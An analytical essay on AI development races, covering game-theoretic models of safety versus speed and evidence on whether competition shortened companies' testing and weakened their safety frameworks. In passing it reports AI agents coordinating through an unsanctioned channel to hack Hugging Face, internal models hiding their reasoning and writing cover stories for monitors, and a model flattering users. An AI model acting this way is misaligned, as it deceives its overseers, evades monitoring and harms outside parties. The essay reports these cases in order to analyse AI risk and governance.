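- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
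- The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first.
- That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds.

The number *e* measures the enmity between teams. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number *μ* measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If *μ* is 1, the least able team can tie with the most able team by dropping every precaution while the most able team keeps all of its own.

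Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All teams then face the same decision, choose the same *s* and win with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the cut gains it *εse*/*μ*. The cut also makes a disaster *ε* more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

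*s* = *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is larger than 1.

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and full enmity, safety and the risk of disaster are both one half. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model, and under its payoff formula each team's expected payoff is 1/4. If both teams chose complete safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 1/2. A windfall clause, which is a promise to share extremely large profits, would reduce enmity by making losing less bad. In this example, halving enmity eliminates the risk.

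Next, suppose each team knows its own capability but not the others'. If safety is a fixed multiple *k* of capability, balancing gain and cost in the same way gives *ke*(*n* − 1) = 1 − *k*. A team with capability *c* therefore chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1.

If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team has to lower its own safety to *s* − Δ. Its payoff would then be *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*.

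With *μ* = 1, the risk of disaster is:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their capabilities. Each team then has to weigh the danger of cutting corners as if it had an average chance of winning. A team that knows it is weak will probably lose anyway, so it risks little by being reckless, and stronger teams lower their own safety to stay ahead of it. With two teams and full enmity, a team that knows it has the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of 0.5, which is what every team would choose if none knew their capability, and all less capable teams choose a lower level.

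When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The average capability gap between the best two of *n* teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1). When *μ* = 1, that is a third for two teams and a sixth for five. With full enmity, the leader's safety equals the gap, so the average risk of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, as in the table.

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but lowers it when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is large. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. At half enmity, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3% when *μ* = 5, but raises it from 56% to 72% when *μ* = 1.

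*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) points out that the 2013 model leaves out luck, because the team with the highest score always wins. In the 2023 model, two states compete, and the probability that a state with performance *k₁* beats one with performance *k₂* is 1/(1 + e^(−*m*(*k₁* − *k₂*))), where *m* is the race's "decisiveness". A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when it is 6, and almost always when it is 30.

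Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because states gain little from cutting corners when luck will probably decide the winner. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes the race safer. Public information leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but desperately if they learn they are close. In the main example, with enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. The finding that openness is dangerous therefore applies mainly to races that a small lead would decide.

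The model's historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on several sides were still publishing important results. Once the estimates had narrowed, the American government spent heavily and the work became secret and hurried. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which might explain the change equally well.

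### Laggards and safety research

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. Each repeatedly decides whether to deploy it now or wait until it knows how to do so more safely. A disaster harms both. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it uses the technology even while behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader. This reverses the 2013 result for public capabilities, because a laggard that catches up no longer has to rely on technology it barely understands.

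In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing companies were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind, which gives some support to the idea of the reckless laggard. They also responded to their opponent's last move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which had language models play the same kind of game, explains the rules. Unsafe development gives a higher payoff in every round, a race lasts nine rounds on average, and each unsafe choice adds to the chance that the player loses everything at the end. Only the player who took the risk suffers that loss, so the experiment cannot show how people would treat a disaster that hits everyone.

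Safety research can increase the risk of disaster if it leads developers to use systems they would otherwise have considered too dangerous. Economists call this risk compensation. Suppose two rivals could each deploy a modest system with a 5% chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 20% chance, and both choose the modest one. Researchers then cut the danger of the powerful system to 15%. If that is low enough for both rivals to switch, each deployment becomes three times as dangerous. If the research had cut the danger to 2%, both would have switched and each deployment would have been safer than before.

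Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model in which competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. The group thinks it very unlikely in practice that a breakthrough would leave the total risk higher than before. In the model, safety research helps most when companies already build the most powerful systems they can, because they cannot respond to it by taking more risk. This is a reason to expect safety work to help in a reckless industry, though perhaps by less than the researchers hope.

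### When developers copy whoever is doing well

Real developers may imitate successful competitors instead of calculating an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population that behaves this way. Each race has many rounds, with a small benefit for each round and a large prize at the end. A careful developer moves at speed 1, while a careless one moves at speed *v* but loses everything with probability *p*.

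If everyone is careless, the group reaches the final prize *v* times as fast as if everyone were careful, but keeps it only with probability 1 − *p*. When the prize is soon within reach and worth far more than the benefits along the way, the group is therefore better off careful if *v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1.

A careful developer gets half the prize against another careful one and nothing against a careless one, a total of ½. A careless developer gets the whole prize against a careful one and half against another careless one, and this total of 1½ is multiplied by *v*(1 − *p*). Carefulness therefore spreads only if 3*v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1.

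At a speed of 1.5, the group prefers carefulness when *p* is above 33%, but carefulness spreads by itself only above 78%. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps between these two values, is unnecessary above 78%, and does harm below 33% by slowing everyone down.

The 33% figure depends on whose losses count. The model defines "social welfare" as the developers' average payoff. The results hold when a setback also hurts the other developers in the race, but the model leaves out losses to people outside it. A one-in-three chance of failure may be acceptable for a new product, but not for a system whose failure could kill bystanders.

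This objection applies less to their second finding. When the final prize is very distant, the benefits of each round matter more and careful developers usually take over. Believing that the prize is near can therefore make developers more reckless, even if the technology and its dangers stay the same.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would rather both cooperate than both defect. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will help, and the rabbit if not. Both games can end badly, but in a stag hunt neither side wants to break an agreement that it trusts the other to keep.

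*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, shows that the same race can be either game. Give each side 0 if nobody builds superintelligence, 1 for winning safely, −1 for a rival's safe victory and −9 for a disaster. The sides are evenly matched, and only the first system matters. The expected payoffs then depend on the probability of disaster:

| What happens | 5% risk of disaster | 20% risk of disaster |
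|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| You build, the rival waits | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| You wait, the rival builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

If the probability of disaster is 5%, building is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, building is still better if the rival builds but worse if the rival waits, so the game is a stag hunt. If a disaster is *d* times as bad as winning is good, the game changes from the first kind to the second at a disaster probability of 1/(1 + *d*), which is 10% when *d* is 9 and 1% when *d* is 99. How bad it is to lose to a rival doesn't affect this threshold.

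The size of the risk does affect how much trust the sides need. In the 20% column, waiting is the better choice if you think the rival is at least 44% likely to wait too. If the risk of disaster is 12%, just above the threshold, you need to be about 81% sure that the rival will wait. An agreement can therefore be in both sides' interests and still collapse because neither can check whether the other is keeping to it.

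*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier conclusion. In its model, the size of the catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision, so rivals deploy early as if the danger did not exist. The table shows when this reasoning works. Someone builds in both of the last two rows, so the expected loss from disaster is the same in each and cancels out when you compare them. It doesn't cancel between the first two rows, where your decision determines whether anyone builds. You should therefore ignore the shared danger only if you are certain that your rival will build.

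*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that countries could choose a moratorium out of self-interest. In its main case, racing has an 85% chance of avoiding disaster. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, which is the same quantity as enmity. If two evenly matched states both keep to a moratorium, each can expect 1 minus half that advantage. If a disaster is worth 0, a state that races can expect at most 0.85, even if racing guarantees victory. So neither state would want to break the moratorium if the advantage were below 0.3.

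Which of the two games applies depends on how likely each side thinks disaster is, and how bad it thinks disaster would be compared with how good winning would be. If one government puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%, the first builds whatever the second does, and the second does best to build as well. The rewards are also personal. A commenter on the essay observed that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see victory as a matter of life and death, which lowers *d* and makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely.

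### Races in which developers can slow down

Companies in these games choose once between building and waiting, but real companies can change speed as they go. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can race, pause or move at any speed in between at every moment. Safety advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. While the leading firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. Each firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own progress and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

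Pacing means that both firms advance together exactly as fast as safety does. If the risk while racing is a constant *λ*, the results depend on two cutoffs:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), permanent pacing cannot last, because the growth that the firms give up is worth more than the safety they gain.
- If *λ* is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are stable.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and racing is not. Slowing down pays for a while even against a rival that never does.

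With *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 when safety moves at half the firms' top speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 when it moves at nine tenths of that speed. Faster safety research therefore makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms have to give up less growth. This is the opposite of risk compensation. It occurs because research in this model moves a safe limit forward instead of making a dangerous option slightly less dangerous.

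The middle range of risk resembles a stag hunt. A firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build up a lead before its rival responds, so pacing survives only if that delay is short. Pacing can survive any delay when risk is high, but none when risk is low. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that transparency about internal models is important. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that transparency can be dangerous, but in their model, states choose a level of safety once and cannot respond to what a rival does later.

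*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a common rule would slow the race. In the model, three companies advance from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the risk is 4.1%.

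Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and adjusted the model until companies chose to race at that speed. The calculation therefore explains an assumed race and isn't evidence that companies are racing this fast. The benefit of slowing down also depends on the optimistic assumption that a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been, and that further years keep cutting it at the same rate, however long the companies take.

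Gan's more original contribution is to separate two causes of haste. Companies compete for a prize, and each bears only part of the danger its own speed adds. Each cause's share of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule depends on which cause is removed first. On average, the prize accounts for 65% of the difference, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. In the model, if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace, but real companies publish late and keep much to themselves.

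### Whether more rivals make a race more dangerous

The models disagree about how competition affects risk, mostly because they assume different sources of danger. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, they spend more of the total on speed, and the risk rises. Beyond a critical market size, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. This can be rational for a firm if dropping out would still leave it exposed to disasters caused by its rivals.

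Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that competition is most dangerous between two rivals. Each player chooses how much to restrict its technology, and a catastrophe happens if anyone crosses an unknown threshold. Only the least restrained player affects the risk, so the others gain nothing by being stricter. In equilibrium, all players are equally reckless, at a level set by the one who most wants to win. With *N* players, the advantage from loosening restrictions is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which falls from 0.25 for two players to 0.16 for five, because a small improvement is less likely to decide who wins when there are more players.

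Adding players to the race can raise the pressure to put speed before safety, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who badly wants to win. If the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe, going from two players to five lowers the pressure by about a third. But if one of the new players values winning twice as much, the pressure ends up higher than it was with two.

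Gan assumes that each company can cause a catastrophe by itself. Adding companies then raises the total risk, even when each slows down a little. This assumption seems closer to the present situation, in which every frontier developer trains its own models and could lose control of them.

Rivalry can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may hurry to deploy first, or may hold back so that a competitor makes the expensive mistakes. They are more likely to hurry when their technologies are more alike.

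### Testing the shared assumptions

Most of these models have one prize and one finish. That fits a race for a decisive strategic advantage much better than a market in which customers keep changing providers. If the winner takes only part of the prize, losing is less bad and enmity falls.

A single finish also means only the winner's safety matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the loser's tests cause disasters too. When the winner and the loser contribute equally to the danger, a state that cuts corners adds only half as much risk as before for the same competitive gain. Under their formula, the no-information risk in the first row of the earlier table rises from 50% to 75%.

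Another assumption in the models is that every precaution slows development, but some safety work also makes a product better, such as work that helps a system do what customers ask. Suppose that in the 2013 model the first 0.3 of safety does not slow a team down. Two fully hostile teams with no information would still choose 0.5. Five such teams would choose 0.3 instead of 0.2, which lowers the risk from 80% to 70%. Precautions that don't slow teams down therefore reduce risk only where competition would have pushed safety below the level they provide.

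A disaster may also ruin only the team that caused it. Its rivals are then no worse off than if that team had won safely, so they gain less by overtaking it if it is reckless. With five teams, half enmity and no information, the equilibrium risk falls from 60% to 30%. With full enmity the risk doesn't change, because the teams already consider losing as bad as a disaster.

The least realistic assumption is probably that everyone knows the payoffs and the odds. Experts disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe. Those who think the danger is small are more willing to start an AI company and push it hard, so they are overrepresented among the people who run these companies. In Polborn's model, one player who thinks the danger is small is enough to set the level of risk for everybody.

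### When rivalry raises the risk

Rivalry is most dangerous when a small lead wins a large prize that the winner will not share, when precautions slow developers down, and when each developer expects the others to go ahead regardless. Hidden progress adds to the danger if developers would otherwise hold back together, but if they would race anyway, the danger grows when they learn that the race is close.

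Rivalry adds little risk when winning depends more on luck than on speed, when losing is tolerable, or when a developer's failure mostly harms that developer. It also adds little when disaster is so likely and so bad that slowing down is the better choice even if a rival keeps racing. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do, and an agreement that both can verify may be enough to prevent a race. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, models a pact in which the lagging country agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without anyone to enforce it.

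A developer's decision to wait may change the chance that a rival deploys first, which the calculation at the start of the case for deploying early treated as fixed. With the same made-up risks as before (20% for deploying now, 10% for waiting successfully and 40% for the rival's system), suppose that chance is 50%. Waiting then ends badly 25% of the time, so deploying now is better. But if the rival is racing mainly because it expects the careful developer to race, a credible decision to wait might lower the chance to 20%. Waiting would then end badly only 16% of the time and would be better than deploying now.

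## When AI companies release before they understand the risks

In race models, developers give up safety to gain speed. A release that went badly doesn't prove that a real company made this trade, because a company with no competitors might also release too early. To check for competitive pressure, we can ask whether the company would have released the system at the same time and with the same precautions if it had had no rivals.

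### Using the no-rivals test

Suppose a company tests a model for two weeks but would have tested it for ten if no one else were building a similar one. Competition has then shortened testing by eight weeks. If the company would have stopped after two weeks anyway because its staff thought that was enough, competition did not shorten testing at all, even if the release goes badly.

Competition only partly explains why AI companies want revenue. A monopolist also loses sales every month it delays a release, and its investors also want their money back. If a month's delay costs a company $200 million in sales that nobody makes and $300 million in sales that go to a competitor, removing the competitor would eliminate only the $300 million loss.

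Knowing what people inside a company believed at the time of a release helps to distinguish pressure from other causes. A company under pressure knows that more testing would be useful but releases anyway. An overconfident company sees no need for more testing and is later surprised by problems. A company can also have good grounds for thinking a release is safe, and be either right or unlucky. These causes mix, because a team with a deadline is more likely to read an ambiguous test result as a pass.

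Nobody can observe how a company would behave without rivals, so the evidence about competition's effect is indirect. It consists mostly of what employees tell reporters, what companies write in their own policies, and how a company behaved when it had fewer competitors.

### Why understanding lags behind capability

Most of what a company knows about a new model's risks comes from evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves. Staff also learn from them how models go wrong, such as by cheating on a task to get a higher score. A safety case is more ambitious. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes it as a comprehensive, structured argument from evidence about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement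 learning (training by trial and error with rewards). But it called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has seen before.

Rare failures take many trials to find, and those trials can't start until there is a model to test. If a model gets through 1,000 independent trials without failing, a tester can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. At a million uses a day, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. The estimate also assumes that the trials resemble real use.

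Frequent releases make thorough testing harder. The change history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, gives an example. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between full assessments of a model from three months' worth of improvements to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over comprehensive ones. Anthropic also conceded that the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large a safety margin a model needs.

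More capable models can also undermine the tests. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes advanced internal models that hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. A company learns less from a month of testing such a model than from a month of testing a weaker one, so it needs to test for longer, while competition gives it a reason to shorten testing.

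### Where the pressure comes from

Customers are the most direct source of pressure to release early. Few businesses change provider in a given year, so a company that releases late can lose new customers to whoever has the best model and may not win them back for some time. In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT as Google and Anthropic gained on it, according to a Financial Times report summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Delays Products Amid Competitive Pressure*. OpenAI delayed some of its other products, so competition can slow one release while it speeds up another.

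Some precautions take computing power away from other work. In August 2026 OpenAI said its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. A company that adds such monitoring without adding chips can do 1/1.2, or about 83%, of the monitored work it did before. A rival that skips the monitoring can do a fifth more work with the same chips.

Fundraising and stock listings also create deadlines. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026, and that the company described the change as streamlining before a listing. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the team had been disbanded, saying that it still existed and that its research leaders all reported to the head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams now have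 separate responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It is hard to tell from this whether OpenAI is doing less safety work. Investors would also want a tidy organisation even if OpenAI had no competitors.

The need to recruit and keep researchers can push a company to move faster or slower. Researchers may prefer a company with the strongest models, but some leave if they think it is reckless. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several senior safety staff who had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused some of its work that August.

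A company may also fear that a less careful rival will take its place (premise 4 of the case for deploying early). Anthropic gives this as its reason for no longer promising to meet certain safety standards regardless of what others do. If one developer paused while others pressed on, it writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This reason appeals to people who care about safety as well as to people who care about sales, so a company that is sincerely concerned about risk can still be swayed by competitive pressure. A company that believes the leader can shape the norms of the whole industry also has a public-spirited reason to stay in front.

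### Shorter tests and late documents

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risk into one week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. One employee told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." A spokeswoman said the company had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

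Some staff evidently thought at the time that a week was too short, which points to some kind of pressure. It is less clear whether the pressure came from rivals, because the timing of Google's conference is only suggestive. The release may also have been safe. In a safety document published in August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's overall risk as medium, which was low enough for release under the company's rules.

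In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models. OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and one of them said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI had far fewer close competitors in early 2023, so this is about as close as one can get to comparing the same company with and without rivals.

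OpenAI may also have shortened its testing because it had become better at it. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported that the company's April 2025 framework relied more on automated evaluations, partly to keep up with faster product development. People who have studied one model also need less time with a similar one. But automated tests check for problems that somebody has already thought of, and they might well have missed whatever the GPT-4 testers found after two months. Efficiency and haste probably both contributed to the cut, but outsiders cannot tell how much each did.

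Companies have also released models before publishing anything about their safety. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to users on 25 March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published the first safety document for the model about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety document, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies may have finished their safety tests in time, but nobody outside could check the results before people began using the models.

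Another episode from April 2025 looks much more like overconfidence. OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days because the model had started to flatter users and agree with bad ideas. According to OpenAI, some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's other evaluations looked good and users in a trial liked the new version. Extra weeks of testing would not have helped unless OpenAI had also given more weight to the testers' doubts.

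Sometimes outsiders cannot apply the no-rivals test. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic decided that one of its security standards need not protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic said that so few employees would be able to steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. That may be right, but a company that had loosened the standard to meet a launch date could have given the same explanation.

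### Safety frameworks that depend on what rivals do

The clearest evidence of competitive pressure is in the companies' own rules. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first do four things:

- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed;
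- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- judge that relaxing its own rules would not "meaningfully increase" the total danger of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

The requirement to tell the public is valuable because a secret relaxation would be much easier to abuse. The third condition is weaker than it looks. Suppose a reckless company's release creates a 10% chance of a severe attack, and each of five other companies would add one percentage point by relaxing its safeguards. Each could argue that a one-point increase is not meaningful next to 10%, but together they would raise the risk by about half.

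A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards when a rival misbehaves does not exempt it from the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal duties such as those under the European Union's AI Act, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond them. As governments require more safeguards, companies have fewer they can choose to relax. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework because its models had outgrown it.

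Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic released a new version that separates what it plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive telling TIME that "unilateral commitments" made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

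The no-rivals test is unusually easy to apply here, because Anthropic itself attributes the change to a "collective action problem" among developers. It also says that the situation it fears, in which a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". The pressure therefore changed the company's rules before it changed any particular release. On a charitable reading, replacing a promise nobody expects a company to keep with a realistic one is more honest, but a firm promise is supposed to be most useful when it becomes hard to keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by any AI company worthless.

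Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all its researchers and engineers or that double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
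| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until it matches or exceeds those competitors' overall reduction of risk |

Neither promise applies if two companies are close together and one is careless. Race models suggest that this can be one of the most dangerous situations. It may not be far off, given how short leads are and how much METR found Anthropic had sped up. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but that leaves the decision to the people under pressure.

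Google DeepMind also wrote, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, that some precautions have much less social value unless everyone takes them, and that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted something similar. This is a fair point about some precautions, such as protecting a model's weights, which does little good if thieves can steal an equally dangerous model from another company. It is a poor argument about loss of control, because each company that keeps control of its own systems removes one possible source of disaster.

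### What went wrong in July 2026

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026 to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not released the model behind the agents to the public, so a careful release policy would not have prevented the attack.

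OpenAI's explanation points more to overconfidence than to competitive pressure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that monitoring was not running on the model because, according to the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. A company with no competitors that made the same mistake would presumably have skipped the monitoring too. But OpenAI's explanation doesn't rule out that competition contributed to the mistake. Monitoring uses computing power that a company in a race badly wants for other work, which makes it tempting to decide that a model doesn't need monitoring.

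The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards made it foreseeable. If a court accepts that claim, OpenAI will have a poor defence in saying that it underestimated the model. The suit could also make developers more careful about systems they use only internally, which customers never see and so cannot punish them for.

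### When companies hold back

OpenAI slowed down after the attack, which is evidence that competition does not override everything else. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI says that it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold. It had moved research to more secure systems one workload at a time, at what it called "great cost and delays".

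A written rule also seems to have had some effect. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "Critical" capability needs strong safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its upcoming model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and extended monitoring to all use of Astra with software tools. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* and said the model required stronger safeguards. A company determined to ignore its framework would have had a motive to rate Astra just below Critical.

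Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that it would not need one if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observes that the two companies now seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. She also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

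These pauses followed embarrassing incidents and lasted weeks. They show that a company can tolerate a short delay when its main rival has similar problems, but they are weaker evidence of whether it would wait a year because of a danger that had not yet hurt anyone. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta apparently doubted that a company would, since they signed a letter asking the American government to help build a mechanism for slowing development if necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist.

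Liability gives companies a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on good intentions. It works best for harms a company can afford to pay for. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. The victims bear the rest, and in a catastrophe there may be no functioning court to hear the case. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calling liability vital but insufficient on its own because "the incentives do not line up".

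Reputation and paying customers help in a similar way, up to a point. A bank that uses an AI agent to handle payments will pay more for one that makes few mistakes and never breaks into anyone's computers. Work that makes a model more reliable for the bank may also make it safer for everyone. But the bank has much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that is very unlikely and would mostly hurt other people. It also can't tell whether a model that behaves well today is hiding something.

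### What employees told Axios

According to Mills's sources, by late November 2026 many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of the question said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

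Her sources are anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the report is poor evidence of what most employees think. The fear is also about a decision the executives had not yet made. At the time, both companies were holding back models far more powerful than anything they sold, as one would hope if nobody knew how to make them safe. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

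One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell access only through narrower products, such as tools for science or business. That would make misuse by outsiders harder. But a company that uses a model to write its code and run its experiments has already deployed it, and the resulting faster research is a large part of what rivals are competing for. Withholding a model from the public might therefore reduce the pressure to sell it early without reducing the pressure to use it early. Anthropic's spokesperson made a related point, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

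### The race to the top

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but thinks it can also spread good practices. His main example is hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its commercial lead, for its mission.

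The history of safety frameworks gives some support to the idea that AI companies copy each other's safety promises. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Governments were also pressing the companies at the time, so Anthropic's example was probably only one of several causes. If companies copy each other's promises, they may also follow each other in weakening them, which would make Anthropic's decision to weaken its pledge more harmful than the same decision by a company nobody imitated.

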